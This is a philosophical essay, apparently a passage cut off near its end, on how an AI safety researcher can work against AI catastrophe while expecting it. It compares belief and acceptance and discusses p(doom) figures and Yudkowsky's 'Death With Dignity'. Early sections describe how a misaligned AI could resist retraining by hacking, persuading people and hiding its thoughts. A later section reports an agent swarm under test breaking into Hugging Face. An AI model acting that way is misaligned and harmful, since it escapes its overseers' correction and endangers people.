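# Acting as if versus believing when one expects AI catastrophe

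## What it means to expect AI catastrophe and work against it

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing grave harm. Some people in the field expect human extinction or something comparable despite their efforts. What attitude can a person take towards an outcome that she works for but does not expect, and can she work for it honestly? Philosophers have addressed parts of these questions in writing about belief, acceptance, hope and sincere speech. AI safety researchers have argued over them since 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, published a post about how to work when the odds look nearly hopeless.

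The catastrophe they fear begins with misalignment, when an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Developers can notice this in a weak system and retrain it, but a sufficiently capable system could stop them. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argued in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026) that an AI system would need only four types of skill to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, lists them as hacking, which would let the system move between computers; persuasion, which would let it get people to act for it; hiding its thoughts; and planning and coordination among many agents. Irving thinks these skills are very close to what AI companies deliberately train for. Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence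 (AI far more capable than any human) without better alignment than they have now. "If that happens then most people could die," Christiano wrote in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

### Credence and p(doom)

A credence is how confident a person is that a claim is true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.03 in a claim is about as confident of it as of drawing a white ball from an urn with three white balls and ninety-seven black ones. Her credence that the claim is false should be 0.97, since the two should add up to 1.

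The best-known credence in AI safety is called p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) defines it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and adds that people mean different things by "doom". Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a world in which people survive but no longer control their society.

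A hypothetical researcher puts the probability of AI catastrophe, her p(doom), at 97%. She has read the arguments and worked in the field for some years, and she continues to work in it.

Jake Gold, a software engineer, argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026) that figures like hers mislead. He points out that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no field has a track record of predicting one, so a percentage from a laboratory scientist sounds more authoritative than it is. Some of the people who give such figures partly agree. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for early work on neural networks, puts the risk at 10–20% but calls all such estimates wild guesses, Axios reported. Irving also disclaims precision. Gold's objection is a good one against anybody who offers p(doom) as a measurement, but it is weaker when p(doom) only reports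 how confident somebody is, which is all a credence is. Even so, the researcher's 3% is a rough figure. She could probably not defend 3% against 6%, though she could say why she does not think it is 60%.

### Three things that "success" can mean

When people ask the researcher whether she thinks she will succeed, they could be asking about any of three claims. The outcome claim is that AI catastrophe will be avoided. The project claim is that her project will achieve its aim. The difference claim is that what people do now can still change whether catastrophe happens.

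These come apart, and some invented numbers show how. Suppose she is building a test that detects when an AI model is hiding its reasoning. She gives the test a one-in-five chance of working. If it works, she thinks the chance of avoiding catastrophe will be 5%; if it fails, or if she never starts, 2.5%. Her overall credence in the outcome claim is then

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 3%.

So she doubts the project claim (20%) and doubts the outcome claim even more (3%). Even if her test works, she thinks catastrophe is 95% likely. If catastrophe is avoided, she thinks it more likely that her test failed and something else prevented the catastrophe, since that case accounts for two of the three percentage points in her estimate of survival. But she thinks her attempt raises the chance of survival from 2.5% to 3%, which commits her to the difference claim. Her low credence in the other two claims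 does not count against it, because the difference claim concerns a gap between two probabilities, which can exist at any level of probability short of certainty.

A fatalist denies the difference claim. A colleague might also give 3%, but only because there is a slim chance that superintelligent systems will turn out to be harmless by nature. The colleague's figure would stay at 3% whether everybody in the field worked through the night or resigned. The two would give the same p(doom) on a survey but disagree completely about whether there is any point in doing the work.

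Optimists can be fatalists too, because expecting a good outcome can remove the reason to act as thoroughly as expecting a bad one. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes a researcher, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks the current strategies will be enough and quit a safety job because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. That judgement is about one kind of work, so it falls well short of fatalism about everything, but it follows the same reasoning.

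The mathematician Timothy Gowers makes a similar calculation in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had agreed to advise a new institute that Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner, was setting up to bring mathematicians into AI safety. Tsimerman admits that an international treaty would probably do far more good than anything mathematicians can prove. Still, Gowers reasons that if mathematicians cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. By the same arithmetic, the researcher's half percentage point comes to more than forty million.

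The gap is the weak part of this calculation. The researcher has never observed it, and half a percentage point is smaller than any reasonable margin of error around her 3%. She can hold the difference claim without knowing the gap's exact size, but she needs some reason to think that her own work helps. Safety research can do harm, for instance by making a dangerous system easier to sell. If hers did, she would be making things worse, though the difference claim would still be true because what people do now would matter very much.

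The gap may also shrink when the odds are very bad. *Success without dignity*, an older post on how AI takeover might be avoided largely by luck, models the chance of success as a logistic curve, which is flat at the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again at the top. The post places humanity in the steep part, where "marginal effort is most valuable". The researcher places it near the bottom. The slope of a logistic curve at probability p is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.03 at 3%. So if she is right, a small improvement in the world's preparations raises the chance of success less than an eighth as much as it would at even odds. Nobody knows the true shape of the curve, but if the logistic curve is roughly right, a very low credence in the outcome claim weakens the difference claim without refuting it.

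### The odds that researchers state

Few people in the field go as high as 97%, but Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99%, according to Axios. In 2025, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, put the probability of extinction at "at least 95%", according to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), which cites The Times.

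Soares's figure assumes that current trends continue. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Soares for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, summed up the view as extinction *unless* countries quickly agree to a binding freeze on most advanced AI research. Suppose, for illustration, that somebody puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% without a freeze and 20% with one, and gives the freeze a one-in-ten chance of happening. Their overall p(doom) is then 87.5%, and the gap between 95% and 20% is the difference claim expressed in numbers. Somebody who hears only "95%" could easily take Soares for a fatalist, even though the point of the warning is that governments can still act on it.

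People who give middling odds of catastrophe often also say that action can make a difference. Irving gives about 50% and holds that "our actions over the next two to 10 years will determine the outcome". Alex Turner, until recently a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the risk of AI killing humanity within ten years at one in three and added, "It depends on what we do next", according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes.

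Some estimates are low, and at least one has fallen. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026, even assuming no further progress on alignment, Transformer reported. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, considers any figure a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

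Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* advises caution in comparing these figures, because they differ in their conditions, time horizons and definitions of doom. Turner and Hubinger set a limit of ten years, while Irving sets none, and Amodei's "badly" need not mean extinction. The range from 5% to 99.99% therefore overstates their disagreement, though they certainly disagree. For the researcher's predicament, it is enough that a few serious people give odds close to hers and that several more think survival has at best an even chance or is only moderately more likely than not. Someone who puts the odds at 50% is no more entitled than she is to say that catastrophe *will* be avoided.

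### Whether the point of no return has passed

People with this kind of pessimism can become fatalistic without deciding to. *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts published in April, considers whether the AI safety community has passed a point after which doom is "both likely and effectively outside of our control". This definition matches the distinction between outcome and difference, because it requires both that doom be likely and that the community be unable to do anything about it.

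The series begins with the plan its author thought many in the field were following in 2024. They would gain time, mainly through AI companies' voluntary promises to hold back when tests revealed danger. They would also get useful research out of AI systems that were strong but not too strong, and turn that research into technical and political solutions. By 2026 much of this had gone badly. Governance plans had failed, AI had advanced quickly, some of the more ambitious research had not succeeded, and the community had lost much of its independence by putting so much into Anthropic.

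*Have we already lost?* nevertheless answers no. Almost nobody wants to be killed by a misaligned AI, and the American public distrusts AI and large technology companies, though mostly for reasons such as jobs and electricity. Government institutes and company safety teams still exist. Improvised alignment methods have kept working at higher levels of capability than some people expected. The paper also counts it as a reason for hope that the dangers have become concrete, since people reason better about concrete dangers than abstract ones.

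One of these grounds is now weaker. The author wrote that nobody had yet seen coherent, goal-directed agency in AI models, but in July a swarm of agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident makes the improvised methods look less reliable, although it also gives the public a very concrete example of the danger. It doesn't weaken the other grounds, which mostly concern who is still able and willing to act. A reader commenting on the first part objected that "outside of our control" seems a bad test of having lost, because other people might be able to steer even if the AI safety community cannot. This seems right, since the difference claim is about what people can do, including those outside that community. A researcher could despair of her own circle and still think that a parliament or a foreign government had a chance.

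The series gives reasons against fatalism, and the researcher can accept all of them and keep her estimate at 3%, because they are reasons to think that the outcome can still be influenced, not that it will be good.

### Saying a number and believing it

So far the 3% has stood for what the researcher really thinks, but people's stated odds don't always reflect their beliefs. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post from September 2026, an employee of an organisation focused on AI safety recalls putting p(doom) at 5–15%, "purely in a kind of emotional vibes way". The figure sounded suitably serious, but the writer did not "actually believe there's much chance" of the wilder scenarios and found the idea of a model escaping during a test ridiculous. Since the break-in at Hugging Face, the writer has come to see a serious loss of control as the default path, but says "We're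 not too late" and thinks society will probably leave that path.

The writer may never have believed the 5–15% figure, and may have given it because it was respectable while actually thinking catastrophe less likely. Or the writer may have believed the figure without feeling it, as a smoker can know the statistics and not be frightened by them. The remark about not actually believing it favours the first reading. But even after the change of mind, the writer confesses to being "still basically in denial", which suggests that feeling can lag behind a credence that has already moved. This is one person's memory, and that person admits to a habit of bending opinions to fit gut feeling. Still, the account makes the split between stated belief and feeling easy to recognise, and someone who replied to the post described the same split.

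Gowers suggests a motive for stating a probability of catastrophe without believing it. For a long time Gowers avoided thinking hard about extinction from AI, partly for fear of the duties that might follow. Somebody who came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years, and made no great effort to reduce it, might find it hard to look a small grandchild in the face. Somebody who merely recited the number would not have that difficulty. The researcher might likewise say "3%" without believing it, to seem tough among colleagues or to lower expectations, and her case is difficult only if she believes the figure.

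Suppose that she does. Then three claims, each of which many people would accept on its own, seem to trap her:

1. Serious work towards a goal requires believing that one will succeed.
2. An honest person believes, and tells others, only what the evidence supports.
3. The evidence makes success unlikely.

The second and third claims imply that, if she is honest, she does not believe she will succeed. Together with the first, they imply that she cannot be working seriously. But she seems both honest and hard at work, so either she is fooling somebody, perhaps herself, or at least one of the claims is false as stated. The first is the obvious one to question, since it does not specify what she has to believe in. She cannot honestly believe the outcome claim at 3% or the project claim at 20%, but she can believe the difference claim without contradicting the evidence. A defender of the first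 claim will answer that nobody devotes years of her life to making a difference of half a percentage point.

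## Accepting a claim without believing it

A defence lawyer can work hard for an acquittal while privately thinking the client is guilty. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen used this case to separate belief from acceptance. For professional purposes, the lawyer accepts that the client is innocent but does not believe it. If a person can plan and act on a premise she does not believe, serious work may not require believing in success. The researcher with a 3% credence might take success as given when she plans her work and still think it very unlikely.

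### How acceptance differs from belief

Laura Soter's *Acceptance and the Ethics of Belief* quotes Cohen's definition: to accept a claim is to adopt a "policy of deeming, positing, or postulating" it as a premise, in some contexts or in all. Michael Bratman's *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* (1992) argued that people are often guided by what they take for granted in a particular context, which need not match what they believe. Cohen and Bratman differ over whether a person accepts the premises she already believes. Cohen says she does. Bratman treats her beliefs as the default background to her deliberation. On his view, she accepts something when she adjusts that background, by adding a premise she does not believe or setting aside one she does. Cohen's broader usage has the advantage that one can ask whether somebody accepts a claim without first settling whether she believes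 it.

*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) sets out four ways in which Bratman distinguishes belief from acceptance. First, people can choose what to accept, but normally not what to believe. If the researcher were offered a million pounds to believe that survival is likely, she could not earn the money, but she could draft next year's budget on that premise. Second, acceptance can vary with the setting, while belief does not. Soter remarks that it would be very odd to believe on Tuesdays but not on Thursdays that Mercury is the closest planet to the sun, whereas a lawyer can accept a client's innocence in the courtroom and not when out with friends. Third, belief aims at the truth and so answers to evidence, while practical considerations can be good reasons to accept something. Fourth, a person's beliefs ought to fit together into one picture of the world, but the premises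 she accepts in different settings need not.

Cohen also held that belief comes in degrees, which are roughly what credences measure, while acceptance is all or nothing. The lawyer either argues from the client's innocence or does not. This is the least secure of the contrasts. Lennertz allows that there may be partial acceptance, which would relate to full acceptance as credence relates to belief, and suggests calling it an "okay".

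Bratman's cases mostly come from planning. In one, the manager of a construction project gets a range of prices from each subcontractor. She does not believe that every job will come in at the top of its range, and she would probably lose money if she bet on it, but she budgets as if every job will, presumably because running out of money halfway through is worse than having some left over. In another case, out of friendship, a person accepts what a close friend says, though the evidence does not favour believing it. Bratman starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention and need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. They make partial plans, fill them in as they go, and rule out options that clash with what they have already decided. By settling for now what the building will cost, the manager can move on to other decisions, such as choosing the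 roof.

Bratman denies that acceptance is mere supposition or mere pretence. Someone who supposes a claim wants to see what follows from it, and need not be ready to act on the result. Lennertz makes a similar point about imagination. People can imagine that gravity does not apply to them, but they cannot accept it, because they could not reason and act on that basis. The line between acceptance and supposition is not always sharp. Palmira, in *Reasoning simplifying attitudes*, counts it as acceptance when a logician who doubts that a formula is a logical truth takes it to be one in order to derive a contradiction, which many people would call supposing. Pretence is easier to tell apart from acceptance, because a person who pretends is performing and can privately plan on something else. The researcher would be pretending if she talked cheerfully to her funders about survival while budgeting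 for failure, but she would be accepting survival if she budgeted on it, whatever she told them.

The lawyer's position is easier than the researcher's. Legal reasoning, as Palmira points out, aims at a verdict on the admissible evidence rather than at finding out what happened, so a lawyer can argue from the premise that her client is innocent while still doubting it. A court also has a prosecutor who argues from the opposite premise and a judge or jury who decides between them, which limits the damage if the lawyer's premise is false. No one has the job of arguing against the researcher's premise, and if she designs a project on a false one, she may get a bad project. Even a lawyer would be foolish to keep assuming innocence when advising a client whether to take a plea bargain, since if the client is guilty, the prosecution may yet find the proof.

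### Acceptance as an action

Elizabeth Jackson (2020), in *Belief, Faith, and Hope*, treats acceptance as an action rather than a mental state. To accept a claim is to act as if it were true, so accepting it is rational when acting that way is rational. That depends on how likely the agent thinks various outcomes are and how much the agent values each one, which decision theory represents numerically as credences and utilities. Another common model uses beliefs and desires instead. On either model, Jackson argues, high enough stakes can make it rational to accept a claim in which one has very little confidence.

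Jackson gives three examples. In the first, a woman is nearly certain that her long-missing brother is dead, but finding him alive would be so good that she puts up posters and spends a great deal of time searching. In the second, a lost hiker who has run out of food and water comes to a crevice. The hiker would probably fall trying to jump it, but ought to jump because there is no other way to survive. Jackson adapts this example from William James and sets aside the possibility that confidence would lengthen the jump, so that the case for jumping rests on the stakes alone. In the third, a parent who lives by a frozen lake thinks the ice would almost certainly hold, but keeps the children off it because they could die if it broke.

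At the lake, the parent has reason to assume that the ice is unsafe because of the harm that could follow if it broke. The parent may even believe that the ice is solid and still refuse to accept that it is. An AI developer reasons in the same way when they test a new model as if it were hiding its abilities, even though they think it probably isn't.

Jackson is surely right about what these people should do, but it is less clear that each of them acts as if the claim were true. Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, define acting as if a claim is true as doing what would be best supposing it is true. If we suppose that the hiker will clear the crevice, the hiker may as well keep a heavy rucksack on and jump from the nearest spot. A sensible hiker drops the rucksack and looks for the narrowest point, because a fall is likely. A sister who took it as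 given that her brother was alive might keep paying his rent. When she searches, she relies only on the premises that he *may* be alive and that searching may find him, and she believes both.

### Acceptance as holding back a belief

Soter thinks philosophers have left it unclear what happens in the mind of someone who accepts a claim she does not believe. In Soter's view, the person stops her belief from having its usual effects. Beliefs normally influence people's inferences, plans and attention automatically. Accepting something contrary to a belief therefore takes what Soter calls gating: the person has to notice where the belief is influencing her, block it, and redirect her thinking to fit the premise she has chosen.

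Accepting a claim without believing it can be fairly easy. Somebody who accepts that an unpunctual friend will arrive on time for lunch gets there a little early, makes no other plans, and avoids thinking about previous lunches. It is harder for a father who thinks his child has lied about something serious but decides to accept the child's word, because the belief could affect his thinking almost anywhere in their life together. Accepting therefore takes many small efforts over a long time, and a person can do it well or badly. Gating also works on low confidence and uncertainty, so it would apply to a credence of 3% as well as to a settled belief.

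Jackson would say the sister accepts that her missing brother is alive just by acting as if he is, even if she thinks of him as dead the whole time. Soter would say she accepts it only if she keeps her belief that he is dead from guiding her reasoning.

Soter supports this account with research on how people control their emotions. Psychologists distinguish strategies that prevent an emotion from arising, such as avoiding a situation or reinterpreting it, from strategies that control its effects once it has arisen. A well-studied example of the second kind is expressive suppression, which means keeping a neutral face while feeling, for instance, disgust. In the studies Soter cites, suppression took mental effort and interfered with other demanding tasks, and it did not directly stop the emotion from arising. Relying on it in daily life reduced general cognitive performance and went along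 with more negative feeling, and some researchers think it contributes to depression and anxiety. Reinterpreting the situation beforehand is easier to sustain.

This is evidence about emotions, and Soter applies it to beliefs by analogy. Soter concedes that researchers have paid less attention to suppressing an emotion's effects on reasoning, which is what most resembles acceptance. Soter does not describe any study in which people spent months accepting something they disbelieved while psychologists measured the effects on them. Low mood could also lead to suppression rather than result from it, since unhappy people may have more to suppress. Still, the analogy is close enough to be a reason for caution about spending a whole career accepting a claim one can't believe. Soter also notes a slower danger. Someone who accepts a claim for years will look for different evidence and attend to different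 things, and she may end up believing it.

### Which claim the researcher should accept

Suppose the researcher tries to accept the outcome claim, that catastrophe will be avoided. Ross and Schroeder say that a person treats a claim as true when she evaluates her options as she would if it were true. If catastrophe will be avoided, it will be avoided whether she spends the year on her project or on a boat. The only difference is what the year is like for her, and the boat is more pleasant. She might reply that catastrophe will be avoided *because* she and others work to prevent it. But then her reason to work is the difference claim, that the work matters.

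Fallback plans are even harder to justify on the premise that nothing will go badly wrong. A plan for shutting down data centres after an AI system has escaped control is useful only if something does, so every hour she spends on it would be wasted. If Cohen is right that accepting a premise commits people to what they can see follows from it, she could not accept the outcome claim and ignore this consequence. She would also have to set aside a 97% credence in catastrophe at every planning meeting for years, with the drawbacks that Soter describes.

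She can safely accept the outcome claim when making some decisions. If she is choosing between two pension funds and would pay the same into either, she can assume that catastrophe will be avoided, because if it isn't, her choice of fund makes no difference. Some people who work on AI safety want to make more specific optimistic assumptions when they choose research projects, which becomes dangerous when they combine several such assumptions. But she cannot safely assume that catastrophe will be prevented when she is deciding whether to work on preventing it at all.

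The difference claim has none of these drawbacks. Suppose she thinks that a project would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 3% to 3.1%. Let V be the value of avoiding catastrophe and c the cost of the project, on the same scale. Doing the project has an expected value of 0.031V − c, and not doing it has an expected value of 0.030V. So the project is worth doing if

0.031V − c > 0.030V, which means 0.001V > c.

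The project is worth doing if the value of avoiding catastrophe, V, is more than a thousand times the value of the effort it takes, c. This is clearly true if V is the survival of eight billion people and c is a few years of one person's work.

The 3% does not affect the answer, which would be the same if the project raised the chance from 60% to 60.1%. In a thousand worlds like hers, assuming that the project never does harm, catastrophe happens in 969 whatever she does and is avoided in 30 whatever she does. The project makes the difference in the remaining one. She does not have to think that she lives in that world, and she never assumes that catastrophe will be avoided. If a rival project at the same cost would raise the chance to 3.3%, she should switch to it. She could not make that comparison if she assumed that catastrophe would be avoided, because both projects would then be worth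 nothing.

If her evidence supports the difference claim in its general form, she can simply believe it. In Bratman's narrower usage, she would then be relying on a belief rather than *accepting* anything. Her estimate for her own project is much less certain, and she may be only 70% confident that the project helps at all. It could be useful for her to accept, until her grant runs out, that the project helps, so that she does not reopen the question every week. She would be accepting this for a practical reason and only in a limited context.

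Even so, a tenth of a percentage point may not motivate anyone to continue. Philip Pettit thinks hope can help by letting people act as if the odds were better than they believe. But Berislav Marušić denies that someone who decides to do something difficult can merely accept that she will do it without believing it.

### A planning figure for the odds

The calculation used exact probabilities, but the researcher's 3% is only a rough figure. Philosophers call a credence like this imprecise. Lennertz discusses a problem that Adam Elga raised about acting on imprecise credences. Suppose somebody's credence that it will rain tomorrow ranges from 10% to 80%. A friend offers her a bet that loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it does not, then immediately offers another that wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it does not. If she takes both, she is certain to gain $5. But at an 80% chance of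 rain the first bet loses $5 on average, and at a 10% chance the second loses $7.50. She could therefore justify turning down each bet by using a different figure from her range, and Elga thinks that turning down both is irrational.

Sarah Moss's solution is that a person making a decision must identify with one precise credence within her range, and that people usually cannot switch quickly from one to another. Lennertz argues that identifying with a precise credence means accepting that figure as the probability. The person uses the figure to make decisions, but her imprecise credence doesn't change.

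The researcher could do the same. Suppose her credence in the outcome claim ranges from 1% to 6% and she accepts 3% as a planning figure. The choice of figure would matter if she estimated her project's benefit from the logistic curve in *Success without dignity*, rather than already knowing that the project added a tenth of a percentage point. On that curve, a small improvement in the world's preparations does nearly six times as much good at 6% as at 1%, so a project that looks too expensive at 1% might be well worth its cost at 6%. If she planned on 6% in the week she started a project and on 1% in the week it needed more money, she would keep abandoning projects she had started. Lennertz calls such repeated, effortless switching fickle and says that it defeats the purpose of acceptance.

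She might be tempted to plan on 20% to keep her team's spirits up. Lennertz thinks it is usually irrational to accept a probability outside one's range, but allows exceptions. Suppose you think there is a 1–5% chance that your lost keys are in your office, and your partner will help you look only if you accept that the chance is 25%. It can be reasonable to go along if you need the help. A colleague who refused to plan on anything below 20% might put the researcher in a similar position. But on the logistic curve, a small improvement looks about five and a half times as valuable at 20% as at 3%, so the team could take on projects that are not worth doing.

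### Whether acceptance is redundant

The main objection is that acceptance adds nothing once somebody has stated her credences and the stakes. Richard Jeffrey, an influential theorist of probability and decision, raised a similar doubt about belief. Palmira quotes his challenge to anyone who thinks the ordinary notion still has some value: "Show me; I have not seen it at all clearly". *Subjective Probability and Acceptance* (Lance 1995) reports Mark Kaplan's complaint about acceptance itself, which was that nobody had explained how accepting a claim makes any difference to how a rational person lives. The researcher's decision about the 3.1% project seems to prove the point, since it needed only probabilities, a value and a cost. Jackson's account is especially vulnerable to the objection, because if the odds and the stakes already settle that the hiker should jump, calling the jump "acceptance"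 gives the hiker no further reason to make it.

The usual reply is that people cannot do the whole calculation. Ross and Schroeder describe Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. One train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The other costs $2 but has a 50% chance of missing his stop, which would lead to a $5 fine. He compares $3 with an average of $4.50 and takes the $3 train. He ignores the possibility that the fare has changed or that somebody will mug him, because he would run out of time if he considered every such possibility. Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern decision theory, conceded that uncertain consequences must "play the role of sure consequences" in any decision table a person could use.

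This shows that people need premises, but it may not show that they need acceptance. Ross and Schroeder think that beliefs supply the premises automatically, and that people stop relying on them when a mistake would be very harmful. For example, someone may believe that one of two identical-looking sandwiches is almond butter and the other peanut butter, but not rely on that belief when a guest with a severe peanut allergy asks for the almond butter one.

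Palmira argues that acceptance can simplify reasoning in this way as well, and that credences cannot. Suppose somebody is estimating the chance of rain at a tennis match that will be in New York (48%), Boston (48%) or Los Angeles (4%). If she takes it as given that the match will not be in Los Angeles, she has only two cities to consider, whereas if she merely has a low credence in Los Angeles, she still has to include it in the calculation. Alexander Dinges disagrees, because he thinks high credences can also lead people to treat a claim as true. *Belief and cognitive limitations* (2015) argues, against Ross and Schroeder, that people's mental limits do not show that they need all-or-nothing beliefs in addition to credences and preferences. If that is right, the same limits may not show that people need acceptance either.

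Lance has a reply that does not depend on how limited people are. Someone deciding whether to skate on a lake might value skating at +5 if the ice is thick and −20 if it is thin, and staying off at −1 either way. Skating is then better as long as the chance of thin ice is below 24%. But skating on thick ice is worth +5 only if no sniper is waiting to shoot skaters. One can add the sniper to the calculation, but then the values depend on whether the gun is loaded. Lance assumes, without arguing for it, that any finite description leaves out something that would change the values. If so, every such calculation rests on premises that the agent either accepts or treats as certain. Lance's notion of acceptance is more public than Bratman's, since it is a commitment to defend a claim when others reasonably challenge it. But the researcher's calculation plainly has premises of this kind, such as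 that the AI company will let her test its models and that nobody will use her results to sell a more dangerous system.

She also needs premises about what she will do. *Planning on a prior intention* argues that people coordinate their plans by relying on their intentions, which does not require believing they will carry those intentions out. The researcher could book computing time for the second stage of her project on the premise that she will finish the first. She could even design the second stage on the premise that the first will succeed, though she gives that only a one-in-five chance, because if it fails there will be no second stage. She has no comparable reason to plan on catastrophe being avoided, since the project is meant to make that more likely.

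## Acting as if a rescue plan will work

The researcher can plan the second stage of her project on the premise that the first will succeed. In a post of 1 April 2022, usually called "Death With Dignity", Yudkowsky rejected extending this reasoning to the whole project. The extended argument is that if her plan is the only one that could prevent catastrophe, and it turns out to be hopeless, everyone dies whatever she does, so she may as well assume that it will work.

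### What was a joke and what was not

The post announced a new strategy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, so people should help it to "die with slightly more dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) calls this "ostensibly" an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky encouraged the doubt. When an imagined questioner asks at the end whether it is all a joke, he answers "Why, of course!" and then advises the questioner to decide which world to live in by working out what is true.

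A colleague at MIRI later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that only the title and that last answer were jokes. MIRI did not require its researchers to share Yudkowsky's outlook, and not all of them did. In a survey a year earlier, five of them gave estimates of the risk ranging from 66% to 98%. But Yudkowsky's own pessimism was real. Ladish (2022), in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, points out that he had used the phrase repeatedly in conversations in late 2021. In one of them he said that he saw no way out through hard work alone. He said people could only hope for a miracle, meaning a surprise that proved his picture of the situation wrong in a helpful way, and that trying to die with more dignity was probably how to prepare for one.

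By "death with dignity", Yudkowsky means nearly the opposite of what the phrase brings to mind for most people, a terminally ill patient who stops fighting. When a questioner in his post asks whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, he replies, "Don't be ridiculous. How would that increase the log odds of Earth's survival?" He did add that he was tired and would try a little less hard from then on. An Indian newspaper, DT Next, ran a profile that described him as moving from a losing battle over alignment towards acceptance.

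### Why not assume that the plan will work

The questioner also has a clever plan to save the world, but knows of arguments that the plan will almost certainly fail. If those arguments are right, everyone dies anyway, so only the worlds where the plan could work seem to matter.

Acting as if an assumption holds is correct in one case, when nobody can survive unless it holds and the researcher can't affect whether it does. The chance of survival is then the chance that the assumption holds, multiplied by the chance of surviving if it does. Since she can't change the first number, she should choose the plan that makes the second as large as possible, which is the plan she would choose if she took the assumption for granted. But she thinks there are other ways to survive, since two of her three percentage points come from worlds in which her test fails.

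Yudkowsky first answers that someone who assumes a falsehood because the truth is uncomfortable has stopped living in reality. The questioner asks what is wrong with the scheme in terms of expected utility, and Yudkowsky then gives four more arguments.

One concerns what the surviving worlds are like. Helpful surprises do happen, he says, but the particular surprise that somebody's scheme needs is much less likely. If humanity survives, it will probably be because something unexpected happened and some people could use it, having kept their resources and an accurate view of the situation. Suppose the researcher's scheme accounts for a tenth of a percentage point of her 3%. Something else then saves humanity in 29 of every 30 surviving worlds, and if she takes her scheme's success for granted, she has no reason to prepare for any of them. She might spend her whole budget, or fall out with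 people whose ideas she thinks are worse. This doesn't give her a reason to drop the scheme, because somebody's scheme probably does work in most of those worlds, and somebody had to develop it first.

Yudkowsky also argues that people do not stop at one assumption. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true and so may as well suppose it false. Imagine that the researcher's scheme needs an AI company to let her study its models during training, governments to delay a dangerous system by two years, and a method that works on small models to work on large ones. She gives each a 20% chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all three hold is

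0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Then she realises that rival companies would have to copy the method too. If she also gives that a 20% chance, the chance that all four assumptions hold is 0.16%. She thinks humanity has a 3% chance of surviving, so after three assumptions she is already planning for a world less than a third as likely as survival. After four, she has stopped thinking about nearly 95% of the worlds in which people survive, even if everyone survives in all the worlds she still considers.

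These figures treat the assumptions as independent. A government willing to delay a dangerous system might also force companies to open their models to outsiders, and if the second and third assumptions each had a 60% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three holding would be 7.2%. But people add assumptions to rescue a plan, and there is no general reason for assumptions chosen that way to come true together. Yudkowsky says that if there were a sound argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once, and that people who reason like this usually don't count how many times they have used it.

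His third argument is that plans which look workable usually fail. He expects alignment to be like building rockets or securing computers, but harder, because nobody has done it before and nobody can fully test a solution in advance. He says a plan that seemed to him certain to work in theory might have a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance would have none. He gives no data for this, and the colleague who explained the jokes also said that the post's zeros were not literal. A milder version of the argument requires no special pessimism about AI. Anyone who picks the best-looking of several plans has probably overrated it. If the researcher's 20% figures are first impressions, she should lower them, and at 10% each, the chance that all three assumptions hold is only 0.1%.

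Finally, desperate schemes do harm. Yudkowsky says that they take money and people away from work that would help in more likely worlds, and that those who dismiss objections with "we're all doomed anyway" tend to invent bad schemes. Suppose a scheme would raise the chance of survival from 3% to 5% if its main assumption holds, and lower it from 3% to 2% if not. Someone who takes the assumption for granted sees a gain of two percentage points. If the assumption has a 20% chance of holding, the average effect is

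0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4,

a loss of 0.4 percentage points. This seems the most important of the four arguments, because it identifies the mistake in "we're all dead anyway". In the worlds where the assumption fails, people still had a 3% chance, and the scheme has used up a third of it.

Seru (2026), in *Against Desperation*, thinks that people write off too many worlds in another way. Many believe that humanity has lost once AI outperforms the best human experts and lacks the values its makers intended. They therefore assume that nearly all the value of the future lies in a small and shrinking share of possible worlds. Seru thinks that people might flourish alongside such AI. If so, a desperate scheme risks more than its inventor has taken into account, although Yudkowsky would regard this friendly outcome as another comfortable assumption.

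### Counting in log odds

Yudkowsky measures dignity in bits of humanity's log odds of survival. The odds of survival are the probability that humanity survives divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the log odds are the base-2 logarithm of that number, so a project that doubles the odds adds one bit of dignity. The logistic curve becomes a straight line on this scale, so the same improvement in the world's preparations adds the same number of bits however bad the situation is.

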